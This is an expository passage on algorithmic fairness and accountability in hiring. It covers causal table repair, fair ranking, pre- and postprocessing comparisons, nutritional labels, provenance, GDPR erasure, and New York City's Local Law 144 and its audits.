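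Testing the rule directly would require a complete model of what causes what, which employers rarely have. Salimi and colleagues proved that a simpler condition is enough. The Markov boundary of an outcome is the smallest set of attributes that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting it. If the boundary contains only admissible attributes, the procedure is fair. In training data, this means that among people with the same admissible attributes, the recorded outcome must be independent of the protected and inadmissible ones. A classifier that closely reproduces the patterns in such data will also be fair.

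If the data fails this test, the system repairs it by adding or deleting rows. Suppose that strength of application is the only admissible attribute, and that among equally strong applicants the table holds three rows:

| Gender | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Man | Hire |
| Man | Reject |
| Woman | Reject |

Independence requires each gender to appear with each outcome, and the table has no hired woman. Adding one repairs it. Deleting the hired man also works, because everyone left was rejected, and so does deleting the rejected woman, because only men are left. Deleting the rejected man would strengthen the dependence, leaving one hired man and one rejected woman.

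Real tables contain many identical rows, so the proportions have to match as well. Suppose the employer hired 4 of 8 equally strong men and 1 of 4 equally strong women. Adding two hired women would raise the women's rate to 50 percent. So would deleting two rejected women, or adding one hired woman and deleting one rejected woman. Salimi and colleagues look for the repair that changes the fewest rows, but all three of these repairs change two. Finding the smallest repair is also computationally intractable in general, so they use a solver for logical constraints or an approximation.

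They tested the method on the 1994 census data that Schelter and colleagues also used, treating marital status as inadmissible and age, education, occupation and working hours as admissible. They measured discrimination with their own metric, which compares the odds of a favorable prediction for men and women with similar admissible attributes. By this measure, the most flexible version of the method removed almost half of the discrimination while reducing accuracy by 1 percent.

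On a simplified version of the COMPAS data, they compared their repairs with two older methods for achieving statistical parity. The older methods made the groups' overall rates more equal, but increased the disparity between people with the same number of convictions and similar charges. Some of these increases were not statistically significant.

The results depend on what Salimi and colleagues declared admissible, a choice they say only users can make. For COMPAS, the researchers counted prior convictions as admissible. The Oakland figures leave that choice open to question, because if the police arrest one group more often for the same behavior, its members will accumulate more convictions, and the repair will leave that difference in place. The census experiment has a similar weakness, since gender influences education and occupation. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through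 the Data Management Lens*, point out that this influence may be a bias worth removing.

An employer that writes its own list has an incentive to call almost everything admissible, because the rule then forbids little beyond the direct use of gender or race. Still, the list makes the moral judgment explicit, so a regulator or a rejected applicant could dispute it if someone showed them the list.

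### Parity from the top of a ranking

Many hiring tools produce a ranked list, and people pay most attention to the top. Even if two candidates are equally suitable, one has to appear above the other. Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest showing ties, randomizing the order or plotting the scores.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are women and a manager will interview at most ten people. A list with men in the first five places and women in the next five satisfies statistical parity overall, but a manager who stops after five sees no women. Yang and Stoyanovich therefore proposed measures that compare the groups' shares at successive cutoffs. As *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) explains, the cutoffs might be the top 10, the top 20 and so on, with earlier ones counting for more. Men and women should roughly alternate in the list of ten.

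One way to make a ranking fairer is to change its scoring formula. If equal weights for experience and college grades produce an unfair ranking, the software might suggest weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which stay close to the original weights and apply to everyone.

Another approach sets minimum numbers for each group and then picks the candidates with the highest total score, or utility. This can be unfair within groups, as an example in the 2020 paper shows. An employer has four positions and wants two men and two women, with at least one person of each race:

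| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

Without the diversity rules, the employer would hire the four white candidates. With the rules, the best set is {A, B, G, K}, with a utility of 373. This set is diverse and includes the two strongest white men, but outside that highest-scoring group, stronger candidates lose out to weaker ones. E and F lose out to a lower-scoring Black candidate, I and J to a lower-scoring Asian candidate, and C and D, the strongest women, to two lower-scoring women.

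Some unfairness of this kind is unavoidable. Hiring the best candidate from every group would mean hiring A and C, one of E and F, and one of I and J, or three men and one woman. But {A, C, E, K} gives up only one point of utility, for a total of 372, and includes the top man, the top woman, the top white candidate and a top Black candidate. Only the Asian group is left without its best candidate. The set {A, C, G, I} also scores 372 and includes a top Asian candidate instead of a top Black one, so a rule for balancing the loss may still leave the employer with a choice.

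### Correcting the data or the decisions

Table repair is a form of preprocessing, which changes the data before model training. Postprocessing instead adjusts the trained model's decisions, usually by giving each group its own cutoff score. If postprocessing works equally well, there is less reason to repair the data.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that adjusting a model's decisions after training works at least as well as the other methods they tested. Their fairness goal, equalized odds, requires that qualified people have the same chance of a favorable decision in every group, and that unqualified people do too. They argued that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers combined the methods with models of different quality and held them to different levels of fairness.

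Suppose a plain model is 82 percent accurate with a 30-point gap between groups, and a model trained with a fairness method is 78 percent accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is clearly better. Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" the fairer model by keeping its scores and choosing new cutoffs solely to maximize accuracy. If its accuracy then rises only to 80 percent, its scores are less informative than the plain model's.

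They trained 1,000 models on each of five US census datasets, which ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 million people and covered outcomes such as income and employment. The models combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods, two of which were preprocessing methods. The researchers picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, then adjusted its cutoffs to reach each level of fairness. On all five datasets, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error.

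This is strong evidence against assuming that earlier correction is better. It does not rule out table repair, because Cruz and Hardt did not test the method of Salimi and colleagues, and equalized odds is an awkward goal for preprocessing, which happens before there are any errors to equalize. On two of the datasets, the most accurate model had been trained on preprocessed data. Postprocessing also has the drawback that it may have to decide some cases at random to make error rates exactly equal, though allowing a small gap can avoid this.

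Islam and colleagues, who include Salimi, did test table repair, along with 16 other variants of fairness methods. They found that postprocessing was on average 2 to 5 percent less accurate than methods that had the same fairness goal but intervened earlier. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, whose comparison is more convincing on this point because Islam and colleagues did not hold the methods to the same level of fairness. Islam and colleagues also used the COMPAS and German credit data, which Cruz and Hardt avoided because COMPAS has measurement problems and the German credit data is old and small.

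Islam and colleagues also found that the results of preprocessing varied with the model trained on the data, and that the more complex repairs, including those of Salimi and colleagues, were slow. When the researchers added errors to the COMPAS records of half of the African American defendants and a tenth of the others, most methods that intervened before or during training lost 5 to 10 percent in accuracy. Postprocessing was less affected, although it did worse when race and the recorded outcome were missing and had to be imputed.

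All these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, object that if the records are biased, the measured accuracy is biased too. They simulated loan applications in a biased world and in a fair one, where the protected attribute had no effect on the outcome. They then trained models on the biased records with increasingly strict fairness requirements. As the requirements tightened, the models performed worse on biased records but better on records from the fair world.

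They also used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 68 percent of white applicants and 49 percent of Black applicants. Since no fair-world records exist, they approximated them. One method replaces each Black applicant's values with those at the same percentile among white applicants, much as luck egalitarians would recommend. For models trained and tested on the corrected data, the gap in predicted approvals fell from 19 percentage points to about one, with almost no loss in measured performance.

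The mortgage result is partly circular. The correction removes group differences from the test data, so a model that predicts no such differences is bound to do well on it. The experiment shows what follows from assuming that all groups are equal, but it does not show that the assumption is true of borrowers in Wisconsin. The objection itself is still sound, because Cruz and Hardt's result is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. Those are probably more trustworthy for employment status than for arrests or managers' ratings.

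Table repair has the same problem because it rearranges the same records. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges a similar limit in its fairness method, which cannot correct systematic measurement errors unless the recorded outcomes are close to the truth.

The law may matter more to an employer than either result. Postprocessing requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and since 1991 it has expressly forbidden different cutoff scores for these groups on employment tests. Postprocessing, the most accurate method in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, may therefore be unlawful for hiring in the United States, where the running example is set. The same objection could apply to selecting the top SAT scorers of each race or fixed numbers of men and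 women, although Stoyanovich and colleagues cite compliance with Title VII as a reason for diversity rules.

Preprocessing has a possible advantage, because a model trained on a repaired table does not need an applicant's race or gender as an input. The advantage is smaller in practice, because Salimi and colleagues kept gender as a model input in their census experiment, and the methods in Leininger and colleagues' study use each new applicant's group to transform their record. Islam and colleagues warn that changing the training data may itself violate anti-discrimination law.

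## Transparency and accountability for decisions about people

Applicants can't dispute an employer's scoring formula or list of admissible attributes without knowing what they are. Stoyanovich and colleagues therefore regard interpretability, which lets people understand a system's process and decisions, as essential to responsibility. Publishing the source code rarely achieves it. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, 2018) gives the example of someone who enters their details into a scoring system and gets a 42. The number does not show why they got that score, how they compare with others or how they could do better. Even the code would not show how they compare, because that depends on other people's data. Much of that data is private, so the paper suggests that vendors publish summary statistics, or artificial data with similar properties.

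### Nutritional labels

Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish want such summaries to take the form of a nutritional label, a short, standard description of a dataset, model or ranking that helps people judge whether it suits their purpose. A food label similarly lets shoppers check how much sugar a cereal contains without testing it themselves. In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) objected that audits and reverse engineering leave outsiders to discover how a system works. They wanted the vendor to explain the product instead, since it is better placed to do so.

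Stoyanovich and Howe, in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, list seven properties that a label needs. Four serve the people who read it, and three serve the software that passes data along a pipeline:

| Serves | Property | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| People | Comprehensible | It is short and clear, not a full history of every processing step |
| People | Consultative | Readers can act on it, for example by taking a certification exam |
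| People | Comparable | Related products use the same standard |
| People | Concrete | It gives specifics, not just general statements about the source |
| Software | Computable | Machines can read it and warn of misuse |
| Software | Composable | Labels can be combined when datasets are |
| Software | Concomitant | It travels with the data and changes when the data changes |

Composability is difficult because the labels for two tables don't show how many people appear in both. Suppose a table of applicants and a table of test results each include 40 Native American people, but only 15 of them appear in both. With a coverage threshold of 30, each label would report enough records, but a join would leave too few. The software would have to count again after the join.

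The best argument for generating labels automatically is that handwritten descriptions, such as those in *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Model Cards*, two well-known documentation schemes, usually cover one dataset or one model and can go out of date as soon as someone adds a filter. Stoyanovich and colleagues want the computation to produce the label as a side effect, which they call interpretability by design. But software can only report what it can measure, such as the number of women in a table. It can't measure why someone collected the data or what the people in it agreed to. Stoyanovich and colleagues allow for labels that are only partly automatic, and a person will probably always have to write the rest.

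### Ranking Facts

Yang and colleagues built Ranking Facts, a web tool that generates a label for a ranking. Their main example ranks university computer science departments. The label's Recipe panel lists the attributes in the scoring formula and their weights. The Ingredients panel lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank.

The two lists differed. The formula included the average score of a department's students on the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, but GRE scores did not correlate with rank. This is probably because, as the detailed panel shows, their range and median were very similar in the top ten and among all departments. An attribute that barely varies cannot separate the candidates much, even if its weight is large. An employer could truthfully say that interviews count for 40 percent of the score, but if every candidate gets four out of five,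 the interviews don't affect the ranking.

The Ingredients panel shows associations, which need not be causes. An attribute outside the formula can appear there because it is correlated with one inside it. Other panels compare the make-up of the top ten with that of the whole list and run statistical tests of fairness. In the example, the top ten departments were all large. The fairness tests could handle only attributes with two values, so the researchers had to divide departments into "large" and "small".

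Another panel reports stability, meaning whether small changes to the data or the formula would change the order. The tool fits a straight line to the scores in rank order and treats the ranking as unstable if the line's slope, ignoring its sign, is 0.25 or lower. If the top ten scores fall from 10 to 1 in equal steps, the slope is 1 and the ranking counts as stable. If they fall from 10 to 8.2 in equal steps, the slope is 0.2, and a small error in one score could reorder the list. The test is easy to understand but crude, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply the slope by ten without making the order any more secure.

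Asudeh and colleagues developed a more informative test, which asks how far the weights can change before the order does. Suppose three applicants have these scores for experience and grades:

| Applicant | Experience | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 7.2 |
| R | 5 | 9 |

The order Q, P, R results only if experience gets between 50 and about 52 percent of the weight. Above that range P comes first, and below it R overtakes P. An employer who published that order with a weight of 51 percent might have chosen the formula to get the result. Guan, Asudeh and colleagues (2019), in *MithraRanking*, turned the idea into a design tool. Users state which weights they would accept, and the tool helps them find a stable and fair ranking within those limits.

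Labels may not change what people do. Stoyanovich and colleagues point out that calorie labels do not always affect how much people eat. They quote the economist George Loewenstein's example of a $3 Big Mac with 540 calories and a similarly priced chicken sandwich with 360. A customer short of money may read the label correctly and choose the burger because it provides more calories per dollar. A hiring manager could likewise read that a ranking is unstable and still interview the top five because the vacancy is urgent. Stoyanovich and colleagues call for experiments to find out which disclosures work and for what purpose. The Ranking Facts paper presents a demonstration but reports no such experiment.

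### Provenance for auditors

A label summarizes the current state of the data. An auditor also needs the data's provenance, which is the record of how it reached that state. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich describe a model whose input contains 900 men and 100 women. Someone who sees only this table might try to correct the imbalance by favoring women in the model's decisions. But if the provenance shows that the table came from a database query and that a slightly broader query would have returned 1,000 men and 500 women, changing the query is the better remedy.

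Tools can also track the provenance of individual records. In a 2023 keynote, Stoyanovich showed how mlinspect, the debugging tool for data pipelines, can give each input record an identifier and keep that identifier attached through every operation. After a join, a row carries the identifiers of both records that produced it. An auditor could trace a rejected applicant's row back to the original application and see whether the applicant supplied the years of experience or an imputation rule filled them in.

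Databases have long been able to do this for queries, because each operation has a precise mathematical definition. mlinspect extends the technique to pipelines built from tools that don't share such a definition.

### Why erasure is hard

The right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on the same records. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich argue that deletion must be permanent and "deep", meaning it also extends to everything that depends on the deleted data.

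When a rejected applicant asks an employer to erase their data, the employer can easily delete one row from the table of applicants, but copies may remain in a recruiter's spreadsheet, a vendor's system, temporary caches and backups. The table of interviews may still refer to the deleted applicant number. Average scores and imputed values may also partly depend on the deleted row, and without provenance nobody can tell which ones do.

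Backups make deletion particularly difficult because they exist to restore lost data. If the employer restores last month's backup, the applicant's deleted record returns unless someone has kept a list of deletions to repeat. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich expect engineers to say that the only solution is to rebuild the system from scratch with erasure in mind. Even if a company deletes everything, the person who asked has no proof, a point Abiteboul and Stoyanovich made about Facebook.

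Removing a person's influence from a trained model is also difficult. If a "model" is the average salary of 1,000 people, removing one person means subtracting their salary from the total and dividing by 999. Most models have no such total, so the dependable way to remove someone's influence is to retrain without their record. Researchers in machine unlearning look for faster ways to reach the same result. Stoyanovich and colleagues object that these methods do not account for the practical demands of production systems, such as redeploying the model after each change.

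They also hold that the GDPR covers models trained on personal data, citing a recital in the regulation's preamble on the risks of evaluating people's work performance, health or behavior. The recital supports this only indirectly, since it concerns the risks of processing and does not mention retraining. Erasure can also conflict with auditing, because reproducing last year's hiring decisions requires last year's data, including records that people have since asked the employer to delete.

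### Who answers for the decision

Someone still has to act on the information that labels and provenance provide. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish would let software carry out some duties, such as checking a shortlist against a legal rule, but they would hold a person accountable for every decision, partly because automation caused many of the problems. They see their own job as building systems that "expose the knobs" of responsibility, for example by letting people set fairness requirements explicitly.

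The principle rules out the excuse that the computer decided. It is less clear about who should answer for a decision, because Stoyanovich and colleagues say that this person may be a decision-maker, a regulator, a business leader or a software developer. In hiring, these people can easily blame one another. The vendor built the model, a data scientist chose the imputation rule and a manager set the cutoff. If the manager interviews only the 25 applicants with the highest scores, a human makes the final choice, but perhaps no human has considered the other applicants. The principle has practical force only if a law assigns specific duties to specific people, which New York City has tried to do twice.

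### New York's task force and Local Law 144

The first attempt covered the city's own agencies. A law created a task force, which included Stoyanovich, to recommend procedures for explaining decisions, testing systems for bias, helping people harmed by bias, and archiving systems together with their data. Stoyanovich and Howe had told the City Council that algorithms cannot be transparent unless their data is too. In its November 2019 report, the task force endorsed fairness, accountability and transparency.

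Basic information about the city's AI tools was still a problem seven years later. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit of the city's use of AI. The auditors noted that the city relied on its agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

The second attempt concerned employers. The 2020 paper mentions a bill on "the sale of automated employment decision tools", which would have required bias audits and told candidates which qualifications or characteristics a tool used. The city enacted it in 2021 as Local Law 144. According to the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began that July. An employer or employment agency that uses such a tool in the city must:

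- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish information about the audit;
- notify candidates that it will use the tool, and tell them which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

Violations carry civil penalties. The final law regulates the use of tools, although the bill's title referred to their sale. Employers therefore have the main duty, even though Yang and colleagues had argued that vendors are better able to explain their products.

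Stoyanovich also argued for disclosure in public, writing in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 that employers "should give job seekers more information about the hiring process" and proposing simple, standard labels for job postings. A sample label for an accounting job lists the qualifications (such as a degree and being a "team player"), the data (a resume, a LinkedIn profile and a credit score) and the assessment methods (AI-assisted personality prediction and an interview). In the 2023 keynote, Stoyanovich followed a slide about Local Law 144 with one that read "Great! Now what?" The talk ended with the view that people determine what algorithms and AI become, and that it is up to them to choose the world they want to live in.

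### What the law's audits measure

The required audit compares outcomes only by race and gender, so *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it a disparate impact study. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 40 / 50, or 0.8. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score.

Many tools score candidates without selecting them. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the law's metrics, argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates parity. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only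 those 20, no woman gets an interview. Yang and Stoyanovich's earlier fair ranking measures would detect this disparity because they check the top of the list separately.

Blank fields can distort an audit as well as a model. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so women's selection rate is 0.9 times men's. If another 50 women applied without stating their gender and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.6. Missing demographic data is a common problem in the published audits, which supports the case for examining the earlier stages of the data lifecycle.

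*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, and what evidence to collect. Two competent auditors could therefore examine different things and both comply with them.

### Compliance and enforcement

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the first six months of the law's enforcement. That count does not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many were using tools the law covers.

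DCWP had the same difficulty. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its work, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. He called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's employer guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

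Part of the problem is that the law depends on disclosure. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain, so an employer who discloses nothing may be less likely to attract attention than one who publishes a flawed audit.

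Enforcement may become stricter. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive action from DCWP, which had gained funding and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. This forecast is about the agency's work in general, so it is weak evidence about the hiring law.

### An audit of personality predictions

Researchers can also test a hiring tool without the vendor's cooperation. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), which Stoyanovich co-wrote, examines two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both predict a job candidate's personality from a resume or LinkedIn profile and let employers rank candidates by the result. They report scores for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the traits in the DiSC test, whose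 website advises against using it to screen applicants. Humantic AI also reports the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more.

The researchers tested whether the products gave consistent results when something irrelevant changed, since an inconsistent measurement cannot be valid. They did not try to settle whether personality predicts job performance. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 submitted resumes and 92 submitted LinkedIn profiles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they bought ordinary memberships for about $3,000 and submitted different versions of each person's documents.

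They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the candidates keep exactly the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A standard textbook on psychological measurement recommends at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the traits:

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
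| Adding a LinkedIn link to the resume | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Using a LinkedIn profile instead of a resume | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Scoring the same resume a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| Using the person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

When a PDF replaced plain text, Crystal's steadiness score rose from about 30 to about 60 for two people and fell by about half for two others. Many of the resumes contained LinkedIn links, which Humantic AI used to import information, and its results for resumes and LinkedIn profiles would probably have been worse without them. Among the 27 people whose resumes did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations ranged from -0.310 to 0.297.

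Some of these results are more convincing than others. People may have changed their LinkedIn profiles over several months, and Humantic AI scored resumes with and without a link about four months apart. Crystal's comparison of resumes and LinkedIn profiles avoids both problems, because the researchers scored them on the same day and Crystal gave identical results when they resubmitted a resume. The sample was small and included only technical students. The researchers also did not connect the scores to hiring decisions, so the study cannot show how many people were turned down for a job because of them.

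The audit also found that when a resume contained an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI connected the two permanently. The researchers could then submit a page with only that email address and get back the personality profile, along with the person's name, photo and work history. In one case, the product linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference. Opting out through Humantic AI's website did not seem to work. The product kept the old scores of people who had opted out and still generated new ones.

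A bias audit under Local Law 144 could miss all of these faults. A tool that assigned scores at random would, on average, select men and women at equal rates and get a good impact ratio. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish had described software that assesses candidates from interview videos as "at best an elaborate random number generator". An employer could audit such a tool every year, publish the results and notify every candidate without having to show that the scores were related to the job.
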